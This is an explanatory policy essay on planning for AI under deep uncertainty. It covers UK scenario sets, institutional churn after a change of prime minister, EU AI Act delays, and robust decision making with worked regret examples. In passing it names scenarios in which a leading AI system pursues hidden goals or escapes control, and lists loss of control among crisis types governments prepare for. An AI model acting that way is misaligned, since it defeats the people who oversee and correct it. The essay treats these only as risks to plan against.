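Uncertainty, like certainty, can serve political interests. In 2025, while the OBR was considering a cut to its productivity forecast, *Navigating in the fog*, from the British think tank IPPR, argued that the latest data gave no immediate reason for a change because statisticians revise them so often. The point is fair, but following it would also have preserved a forecast that suited the chancellor. One way to tell whether such advice is cautious or merely convenient is to ask whether the same people would also wait for better data before accepting good news.

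The OBR judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce the economy's potential output, but it made no explicit adjustment because the size of the effect was too uncertain. In a central forecast, this has the same result as estimating the effect at zero. Yet the OBR did include a number for AI's effect, which is also highly uncertain. It may have had more research to draw on for AI. Even so, including the uncertain gain from AI and omitting the uncertain loss from the act both make the public finances look better.

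Scenarios without likelihoods, such as the British set, protect their authors in another way. Whatever happens by 2030, the Government Office for Science can point to the scenario that came closest, and nobody can show that it gave too much weight to the others. Readers can also choose the scenario that suits them without saying how likely it is. A department that wants to promote AI can plan around Augmented Growth, and a security agency can ask for money to prepare for Take-Off.

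### For and against probabilities

The best argument for adding probabilities is that readers will supply their own anyway, usually without writing them down. Written probabilities can be challenged and later scored, which is how Cotra discovered within weeks that her forecast was too low. Even a rough range can be useful. If a panel put the chance of large-scale displacement at 30% to 60%, a ministry whose retraining scheme breaks even at 20% could go ahead without a more precise figure. It would need a better estimate only if the range included 20%.

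The main objection to assigning probabilities to scenarios is that they are unsuited to it. A scenario combines many details, and each one makes it more vivid and less likely. If a scenario has five independent features, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all five come true is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A handful of scenarios also leaves out most possible futures, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

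Dynan and colleagues declined to give probabilities because they found the task "exceedingly difficult", and AI surveys support their decision. Changing the wording of a question moved the median date for full automation by 69 years. If a government printed "40%" beside the Transformation Economy scenario, the figure would look as reliable as the OBR's 56%, which is based on years of recorded forecast errors.

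Most of these objections are weaker if the probabilities apply to single measurable outcomes instead of whole scenarios. For example, experts could give a range for the chance that British unemployment passes 8% by 2030, and the office could publish that range beside the scenarios, along with the reasons experts disagree. Planners could still use the scenarios to test plans, and budget officials would have probabilities to weigh. For outcomes with no useful track record, such as losing control of an AI system, the range might be too wide to guide a decision, and the office should then publish it without narrowing it.

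### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Officials often assume that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this assumption. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. One experiment was run with ordinary readers on the BBC News website.

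People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A ministry that has a range should therefore publish it. "Between 0.9% and 1.5% a year" is likely to reduce trust less than "estimates are uncertain", and it gives the reader more information.

False confidence does its own harm when events contradict it. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux and colleagues showed British adults a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then gave them conflicting information. The conflicting information did less damage among people who had seen the uncertain wording. This matters for AI, where new measurements have overturned several forecasts within months.

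Neither study settles the question for AI policy. Van der Bles and colleagues tested claims about the present and the past, which usually have narrow ranges. A 30-year projection of AI's effects would need a much wider range. The readers in their study also had no stake in embarrassing the source, unlike a minister's opponents in parliament. An independent forecaster has less to fear from such opponents. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), for example, stresses "the limited confidence that should be placed in our central forecast".

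## Short policy cycles and fast-moving AI

Governments preparing for AI face two separate timing problems. Elections, annual budgets and staff turnover draw attention to whatever is due next. AI may also change so much within a single term of office that even an attentive government would act too late. Pension reform has mainly the first problem, since statisticians already know roughly how many people will turn 67 in 2040. A pandemic has mainly the second, because ministers focus on it once it starts but the virus spreads faster than they can pass laws. AI policy has both, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

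### Elections, budgets and reshuffles

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with public spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though the study estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Nobody has similar data for AI, but the incentive is probably much the same. A retraining scheme that takes six years to pay off only adds costs to the annual budgets before then. The next British general election must take place by August 2029, so its winners will be in office in 2030, the year the British scenarios describe.

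Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as UK prime minister on 20 July 2026, without a general election, five weeks after the Government Office for Science published its second set of scenarios. Two days later, the government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet announced the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the transfer of AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. DSIT and the institute had both helped produce the scenarios.

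Eighty-two ministers also took up new roles that week, 24 of them in government for the first time, according to *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Burnham replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers just as the department took over AI strategy.

DSIT had existed for just over three years. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls its abolition "government short-termism" and notes that a restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost productivity. According to the Institute for Government, about 930 digital staff moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in early 2025. About 18 months later, the Government Digital Service moved again, to the culture department.

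The reorganisation also has advantages. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister under Starmer, kept the job and now attends cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former DSIT minister, chairs a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister. Dunlop concedes that DSIT at first struggled to influence other departments. The disruption is greater among officials, whom the Government Office for Science relies on to apply its scenarios.

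On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was relieved he had (Freedman 2026, *What's Plan B?*). His tone had changed by then. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, connects the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools.

Burnham promised a ten-year plan for Britain when he took office, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. By December there was reportedly a "last minute scramble" to add AI to it. The Government Office for Science had published its scenarios before he took office, intending them as a shared baseline for this kind of long-term planning. Some of the plan's drafters may have read them, but the late scramble suggests that the scenarios did not shape the plan from the start, and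 that a real attack did more to get AI into it. This fits the pattern Healy and Malhotra found in disaster spending.

In the United States, a change of government did more to disrupt AI policy and foresight work. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The Government Office for Science describes the new American approach as "growth-first". Since 1997 the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for American leaders, had published an outlook called *Global Trends* every four years. The 2021 edition contained five scenarios for 2040. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the group that wrote it and accused it of pursuing a political agenda in its draft of the next edition. Burnham's reorganisation scattered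 some of the people who might use the British scenarios, but those who wrote them stayed in place.

### How old a scenario set is when it appears

Even a stable government with a strong interest in the future would still have to keep up with AI. The first British set of scenarios was written for a summit in November 2023, was published 17 months later, in April 2025, and stayed current until June 2026. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published on 3 February 2026, covered evidence up to October 2025.

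If the time horizon doubles every $d$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{L/d}$ during a lag of $L$ days. The table uses METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and its post-2023 doubling time of 131 days.

| Lag | Length | Growth at 196 days per doubling | Growth at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD paper, from last evidence to publication | About 107 days | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Second British set, from latest time horizon to publication | About 120 days | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
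| First British set, from summit to publication | About 520 days | 6-fold | 16-fold |
| First British set, from summit to replacement | About 960 days | 30-fold | 160-fold |

These growth factors are rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the faster doubling time as 107 to 161 days, so growth before the first British set was published would be between 9-fold and 29-fold. Nguyen and Fithian criticise the statistical model behind the trend, and the factors apply only to software tasks. But the difference between a four-month lag and a 17-month lag is much larger than any of these uncertainties.

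The Government Office for Science's first set of scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, introduces AI through the chatbots that reached millions of people in 2022. This opening was already visibly dated by the time readers saw it. The office's second set describes systems that have since become agents, able to plan and carry out longer tasks with little human help.

The team had written the scenarios for the summit, so faster research would have done little to shorten the 17 months, but prompt publication would have saved more than a year. A general election and a change of government came between the summit and publication, which may or may not explain the delay. The OECD has much less to gain from publishing faster. Cutting its lag from three and a half months to one would have given readers evidence that was newer by about 0.6 of a doubling.

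Some parts of a scenario set also age more slowly than others. The British axes outlasted the evidence behind them, and the Government Office for Science focuses on outcomes in 2030 rather than individual models so that its stories last longer. An office could therefore revise its stories every two or three years and reissue the measurements every quarter without convening new workshops. At the faster rate, the time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold between quarterly updates.

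### The EU AI Act

Delays matter more when officials are writing a law. The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, sift job applications and help a student with chemistry.

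The EU's member governments began drafting provisions for general-purpose systems in late 2021 but left most of the detail for later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before ministers agreed their position. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for those models that November, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon would have grown about 70-fold between the Act's proposal and that date.

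Slow procedure was only part of the problem; better foresight could also have helped. OpenAI's GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 and could already do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. If the Commission had tested its draft against a future in which one model served thousands of purposes, it would probably have found the gap before publishing.

The final text also lets the Commission update parts of it without sending the whole law back through the legislature. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it, and the Commission can change this threshold or add other indicators.

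The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

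The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warned that the Act would be difficult to amend. This was too strong, since the Omnibus took only eight months. However, a postponement is easier to agree on than new duties, and everyone faced the same deadline. The paper's other warning has held up better. It pointed out that defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power fall outside the Act, and that an early law can commit institutions to a course that AI does not follow.

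### Institutions built for longer views

Several countries have created bodies to protect long-term questions from the electoral cycle. The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs. Once in each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee chooses most of its other subjects itself, but it rarely handles bills and has no control over spending.

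The committee took an early interest in general-purpose AI. In 2021, the year of the European Commission's proposal, it questioned a system based on GPT-3 at a hearing. Finnish MPs saw the kind of technology that had no clear place in the Commission's draft. There is no clear evidence that the hearing changed Finnish or European policy. The committee's most visible achievement is that every government has to write about the distant future and answer MPs' questions on it.

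Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures opened in 2009 and works inside the Prime Minister's Office. It looks for emerging issues, supports national scenario work and trains officials. It has no legal power to make a ministry act, so its influence depends on its access to senior people. The centre has studied AI among many other subjects, but other agencies led the national AI strategies of 2019 and 2023. Much of its work is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to trace its influence. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and ministers who expect to stay in office have more reason to think ahead, whether or not they have a foresight centre.

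The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It created a commissioner whose seven-year term is longer than the Welsh parliament's. The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations, and the body must follow them or publish its reasons for refusing. The commissioner cannot block a decision or impose a fine. In 2019 a High Court judge called the duties in the Act "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and said that judicial review was not the way to enforce them.

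The best-known evidence of the commissioner's influence is the Welsh first minister's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway around Newport, which the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. The first minister cited the road's cost and its effect on the environment, so the commissioner plausibly influenced the decision, but that influence is hard to separate from the concern about cost. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, set five missions in 2023, and none of them is about AI. Many of the powers relevant to AI, including those over data protection and product safety, belong to the British government.

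Israel tried giving such a body more power. From 2001 its parliament had a Commission for Future Generations, which could delay a bill by asking for time to study it. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. Legislators seem to tolerate advisory bodies for longer than bodies that can delay them. This is only one case, but it suggests that a public body on AI with strong powers would need support from several parties to survive.

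These bodies mainly help governments pay attention to the long term. A seven-year term protects a commissioner from electoral pressure but doesn't speed up decisions, and a futures report every four years would be far too infrequent for AI. A parliament could still ask such a body to check that the government updates its AI scenarios and responds to them.

### Remedies for attention and remedies for speed

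Some current proposals would mainly keep ministers interested in AI. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary before DSIT's break-up, wants every department to have a named AI minister with a strategy tied to the next Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years. In *Prepare or decline*, Kendall (2026) notes that every department had a Brexit minister when Britain left the EU. She has an obvious interest in showing that her old department's work matters, but the proposal would make AI harder to forget after a reshuffle. It would also tie departments to spending plans that could soon be out of date, unless the Treasury kept some of the money in reserve.

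The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. Officials are working out how to respond to such an incident. The government is also considering whether to cover loss of control over AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and how to collect reports of near misses. Amending an existing bill is usually quicker than drafting a separate AI law. Khan criticises the government for refusing to promise a separate law.

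International timetables are slower still. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham has promised to push for global safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in November 2027. At the faster of METR's two rates, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold between his promise and the summit. This projection supports Kendall's argument that the work must begin now. Well before the leaders meet, officials could agree on shared tests and on how to report incidents.

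The Centre for Future Generations recommends more technical expertise throughout government, quicker ways to revise policy, and scenarios paired with specific, quantified projections. Expertise helps with both short policy cycles and fast-moving AI, since officials who already understand the technology can react quickly and explain to a new minister why it matters. However, governments will lose that expertise if reorganisations keep driving those officials away.

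Measures that governments can adopt quickly are often easier to reverse. A US president can sign an executive order in a day, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass and has since outlasted a European election and a change of Commission. A new British prime minister could move the AI Security Institute to another department within a week, but a body with its own statute and budget would be harder to move or weaken.

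A government can get some stability and some flexibility by setting lasting arrangements in law and leaving technical details to regulation. The legislature can decide which body monitors AI, how often it must report and who must respond, since these arrangements should survive an election. It can let that body or a minister change technical thresholds, which may need revision within months. Delegating this power reduces democratic control, because a minister could use a technical change to weaken a rule that legislators had fought over. The EU addresses this by giving either the European Parliament or the member governments a few months to veto the Commission's changes to its threshold.

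## Testing policies against many futures

A law meant to outlast several elections has to work in futures its drafters did not expect. Officials can look for its weak points in advance by testing it against a set of futures and noting where it fails. They can do a rough version in an afternoon with five written scenarios, though the full version needs a computer model and thousands of simulated futures.

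### Stress tests, backcasting and shocks

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its five AI scenarios. One is a stress test, in which officials suppose that each scenario in turn has come true. They ask whether a proposed policy would still achieve its aim, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now.

Take a scheme that retrains office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, few people need it. In Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, people would probably enrol and find employers willing to hire them. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030, so the scheme's graduates could struggle to find office jobs. In Take-Off, AI can do almost all office work, and the new jobs call for manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A scheme that taught only office skills would fail there, but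 one that could switch to teaching care work or construction might still help. Officials could write that option into their contracts with colleges now, at little cost.

Officials who designed a policy are badly placed to find its faults, so military planners often give that task to a separate group. Another safeguard is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list every assumption that must hold for the plan to work, including unstated ones, and ask which could fail during the plan's lifetime. One unstated assumption of the retraining scheme is that its graduates will find jobs.

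In backcasting, officials choose the future they want in 2030 and work back to the steps that must come first. For example, if ministers want the shared safety standards in the Augmented Growth scenario to be in force by 2030, allied governments would probably have to agree on them by 2028, and would need common tests before that. The resulting plan may suit only the future they prefer.

*Planning for more than one future*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a variant that reduces this danger. In July 2026 Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies. The group mapped two very different AI futures and worked back from them to identify actions worth taking in 2026 whichever one arrived. There was support for using taxation and public procurement to share the wealth from AI. But the group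 considered only two futures, and participants' support for a measure is not evidence that it would work.

Officials can also add a shock to a scenario. The Government Office for Science distinguishes between policies that might fail, trends that might stop and events nobody expects. In its examples, safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use, the big technology companies fall behind, and the whole world agrees on safety standards. Including good news is sensible because a department could be as unprepared to use such an agreement as to handle a disaster.

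### The health department's three futures

The office's guidance includes one case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high AI capability as given. It thought the important question was how the British health and care system would deploy AI, govern it and capture its value.

The department then reinterpreted the other uncertainties. For example, it took access to mean whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and global cooperation to mean whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. It extended each scenario further into the future to make it more extreme, and compared the effects on patients, staff and equity. It revised the results after interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector.

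Holding AI capability constant across the scenarios kept arguments about the speed of AI progress from taking over the exercise. The scenarios differed instead in things a health ministry can influence, such as how much it depends on foreign suppliers. Evidence available in late 2026 supports the capability assumption for work that a computer can check, though less so for a consultant's judgement or a difficult conversation with a family.

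The drawback is that the department removed the futures in which AI disappoints. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will read the scans could pass in all three remaining futures but fail in Slow Burn. Open Frontier would have tested how hospitals cope with widespread attacks by criminals. Take-Off also has very poor security, but its main danger is a leading AI system with hidden goals, and hospitals would need different protection against that.

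The department also listed the depth of adoption as an uncertainty, yet all three scenarios it kept have high adoption. It could fix this while keeping its assumption about capability by adding a scenario in which AI is capable but little used, which the British set lacks.

### Robust decision making

A plan can work in every scenario in a small set and still fail in practice because all the scenarios shared a mistaken assumption. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain's pandemic plans. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

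Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues proposed at RAND, uses far more futures and reverses the usual order of work. The parties start with proposed policies and search for the conditions in which each one fails, so they do not have to agree on assumptions before comparing policies. Lempert and a RAND colleague followed these steps in an early study of whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax.

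The analysts first set out the uncertainties that the decision-maker cannot control, the available policies, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually as a computer model. The climate study had 30 uncertainties, including the future cost of solar power and the damage from climate change. It compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. The measures of success were global economic output and greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of the century. The model simulated many producers, who chose among energy technologies with imperfect information and learned from one another.

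Next, the analysts run every policy in every future. Lempert and his colleague had a computer search for futures that were as different as possible but still reproduced the economic and energy record from 1950 to 2000. The search produced 1,611 futures, with mid-century emissions that differed by up to a factor of ten. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone consistently did worse than a tax alone or a tax with subsidies, so the choice came down to those last two.

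The analysts then look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. An algorithm searches the results for a simple description, such as "fast adoption and few new jobs", that covers most of the futures in which a policy fails and few of those in which it succeeds. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 150 of the 1,000 fit the description, of which 120 are failures. The description then has

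$$\text{coverage} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{120}{150} = 80\%$$

Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes, and density is the share of futures matching the description that are failures. Adding conditions usually raises density but lowers coverage, and makes the description harder to explain to a minister. Planners using this method identify the uncertainties that matter from a policy's failures, whereas Schwartz's planners chose their critical uncertainties before testing any policy. A different policy may therefore produce a different list.

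The climate study predated these algorithms, so it used a simpler statistical search. Five uncertainties were most strongly linked to emissions. Four of them, such as how quickly users learned from one another, affected how readily new technologies spread, and the fifth was climate damage. A tax alone did best when technologies spread easily and damage was small, and combining it with subsidies did best otherwise. Adding subsidies when the tax alone was better cost relatively little, but leaving them out when the combination was better cost much more.

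Analysts use such results to revise the policies and then test them again. In the climate study, the researchers then used a computer to search the uncertainties they had not examined closely for a future that would overturn their conclusion, and found none. A government could use the result without settling on a probability for severe climate damage. It only had to decide whether it was confident that technologies would spread easily and that damage would be small.

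The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states later used the method in a formal study of the Colorado River. Lempert (2016) reports that the analysts tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures covering water supply, energy, recreation and the environment. They also identified which actions belonged in the best package in most futures and which belonged in only a few. The states could start with the widely useful actions and hold the others in reserve.

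### Regret, with numbers

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. For policy $a$ in future $s$,

$$R(a, s) = \max_{a'} u(a', s) - u(a, s)$$

where $u$ is the value of the outcome and $a'$ runs over all the available policies.

In an invented example, a labour ministry must decide how to prepare for AI. It can wait, prepare a small support system that can expand, or commit to a full-sized one now. The table gives the result of each choice in billions of pounds if AI progress is slow, continues at its present rate or takes off, with regret in brackets.

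| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | −40 (25) | −100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare | −10 (10) | −15 (0) | −50 (20) | 20 |
| Commit | −40 (40) | −20 (5) | −30 (0) | 40 |

In the take-off column, for instance, Commit has the smallest loss, 30. Wait loses 100, so its regret is 70. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is Prepare. If the ministry chooses Prepare, its loss will be at most £20 billion more than the best policy's, whichever of these scenarios occurs.

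Other rules that need no probabilities can give a different answer. The max-min rule picks the policy with the least bad worst case, which here is Commit, because it never loses more than 40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine climate and economics, says max-min decisions are often too conservative. It also warns that none of the usual methods for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer. A ministry that leaves out probabilities therefore still has to choose a rule and defend it.

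Adding probabilities changes the answer again. If the chances are 80% for slow progress, 15% for continued progress and 5% for take-off, the expected results are −11 for Wait, −12.75 for Prepare and −36.5 for Commit. Wait is slightly ahead because the futures in which it does badly are unlikely enough.

### How a bad option can change the answer

Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, Overhaul, which rebuilds the whole tax and benefit system as if most paid work were about to end. Hardly anyone would choose it, because although it would lose nothing in a take-off, it would lose £150 billion under slow progress and £60 billion under continued progress.

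Adding it still changes the result, because the best outcome in a take-off is now 0 instead of −30, which raises every other policy's regret in that column by 30.

| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Commit | 40 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Overhaul | 150 | 45 | 0 | 150 |

Minimax regret now selects Commit, although neither Commit nor Prepare has become better or worse. Decision theorists regard this as a serious defect, since a choice between two policies should not depend on a third that nobody wants. An official who favoured Commit could also manipulate the process to get it chosen by adding an extravagant proposal to the list.

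One reply is that the ministry learns from Overhaul that it could keep its loss in a take-off below 30, which had seemed impossible. This is somewhat persuasive, but only if Overhaul is a real option that the ministry might improve rather than a decoy.

A better reply is to use regret to find weaknesses, not to make the decision. Practitioners of robust decision making often ask in how many futures a policy performs acceptably, and they can define "acceptably" in absolute terms. If the ministry decides that a policy must not cost it more than £50 billion in any future, Prepare and Commit pass and Wait fails, whether or not Overhaul is on the list. The ministry then has to choose between Prepare and Commit on other grounds, and somebody has to justify the £50 billion limit. The ministry should also settle the list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

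### Whether anyone can avoid probabilities

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that a ministry cannot really do without them. Choosing Prepare over Wait makes sense on average only if

$$25\,p_c + 50\,p_t > 10\,p_s$$

where $p_s$, $p_c$ and $p_t$ are the chances of slow progress, continued progress and take-off. A ministry that chooses Prepare is therefore acting as though this were true, and it would do better to say so. Its list of futures also involves a judgement of likelihood, because someone decided which were plausible enough to include. And minimax regret gives the same answer whether the chance of take-off is one in two or one in a million, which no sensible insurer would accept.

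These points are right, but they don't supply the single set of probabilities that a conventional calculation needs. The inequality is most useful for finding the probability at which the better policy changes. If the chance of continued progress stays at 15%, Prepare becomes better than Wait once the chance of take-off passes about 8%. The ministry's advisers then need to agree only on whether the chance is above 8%, though few people who have followed the expert surveys would be confident in distinguishing 5% from 8%.

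The ministry can also try several sets of probabilities. The table shows the expected results for three advisers who disagree strongly.

| Chances of slow, continued and take-off | Wait | Prepare | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | −11 | −12.75 | −36.5 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | −36 | −20 | −30 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | −66 | −32 | −27 |

Only the second adviser ranks Prepare first, but by the other two advisers' figures, it costs at most £5 billion more than their first choice. Waiting could cost £39 billion more than the best choice, and committing could cost £25.5 billion more. The three advisers could agree on Prepare and still disagree about AI. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods of this kind could repair the broken conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public.

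*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. In the example, forecasters would help set the range of probabilities that the ministry tests. If new evidence led every adviser to put the chance of take-off below 1%, the case for Prepare would depend almost entirely on continued progress, and the ministry should reconsider.

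### Testing AI policy without a tested model

All of these calculations need payoffs, and the ones above are invented. For the Colorado River study, the analysts used their client's existing simulation model of the river. The climate model could at least reproduce 50 years of history. Nobody has a comparable model of what AI does to an economy or a society, because AI has not yet transformed one that a model could be checked against.

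*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, uses an untested model that separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that are already automatic. Sytsma ran 81 packages of incentives and disincentives through thousands of futures, varying how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. The study measured growth in income and inequality, regret, and how often each package reached its goals.

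Every one of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads on its own. Sytsma suggests that policymakers who want to keep growth at historical rates while managing inequality could strongly promote vertical automation and moderately restrain horizontal automation.

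A finance ministry would find this hard to apply. Sytsma calls for measures that better distinguish the two kinds of automation within firms and industries, but a single product can involve both. An improved customer service system, for example, answers its existing calls better and also takes over calls that staff used to handle. The study also judges policies by income and inequality, so it could not reveal that a policy fails because of a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control. Finally, a share of simulated futures is not a probability, because an analyst could change it just by including twice as many futures with fast automation.

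Analysts who don't trust any one model can use several. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this because there is no agreement on how to represent each part of a climate and economic model. It averages over uncertain numbers but keeps the competing model structures separate, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across those structures. In the study, this method favours faster cuts in emissions.

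A government could do the same for AI, using one model in which AI speeds up its own development, as in *AI 2027*, and another in which organisations adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It would learn which policies are tolerable under both views, but no number of runs would reveal effects that both models omit.

An untested model is more useful for finding a policy's faults than for approving it. If a retraining scheme collapses in a simulation under assumptions its supporters accept, they have a reason to redesign it, even if the model is crude. But a scheme that survives 10,000 simulated futures may do so only because the model omits the conditions that would make it fail. Governments should be wary of anyone who calls an AI policy "robust" without naming the model behind the claim.

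Without running simulations, Mengesha and colleagues rated how well a government could respond to four kinds of AI crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and extreme concentration of power. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and collected a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They wanted to avoid the bias of an American set of 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies, 12 of which involved terrorism.

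They then considered actions a government might need to take, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each one, they asked whether it applied in the scenario, whether the government could do it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can use the same ratings to draw up different priority lists, depending on whether it wants measures that help widely without backfiring, measures that can stop a crisis outright, or measures that protect against the worst cases.

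Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. The main exception was the rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%. If the general pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before settling its attitude to risk.

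The evidence for it is thin so far. Team members did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not put much weight on the ranking. Every scenario in their library could occur in at least two of the five British futures, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Raters can also easily miss interactions that a simulation would include, such as two measures that compete for the same few specialists. Still, a department could repeat the exercise with its own experts in weeks, without waiting for economists to agree on a model.

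### Resilience as a robust policy

Building resilience is a natural candidate for a policy that works in many futures. Resilience is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, a resilient hospital can still treat patients when its computers fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central.

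Their case depends partly on how they expect AI to spread. If highly capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues predict, governments cannot rely on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them. Some attacks and accidents will still happen, and it will matter how well those affected cope. This argument does not require a forecast of when any particular ability will arrive.

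Spending on resilience does well in an informal stress test against the British scenarios. Even in Slow Burn, hostile states launch frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Open Frontier, attackers have the advantage, so backups and practised recovery plans would be more useful. Transformation Economy has fairly good security, but a benefits system that can expand quickly would help with its mass unemployment. Much of this spending would also help with ordinary software failures, floods or power cuts, which limits the regret if AI progress stalls.

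The need is also growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that resilience should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. This argument may persuade ministers who care more about growth than about safety.

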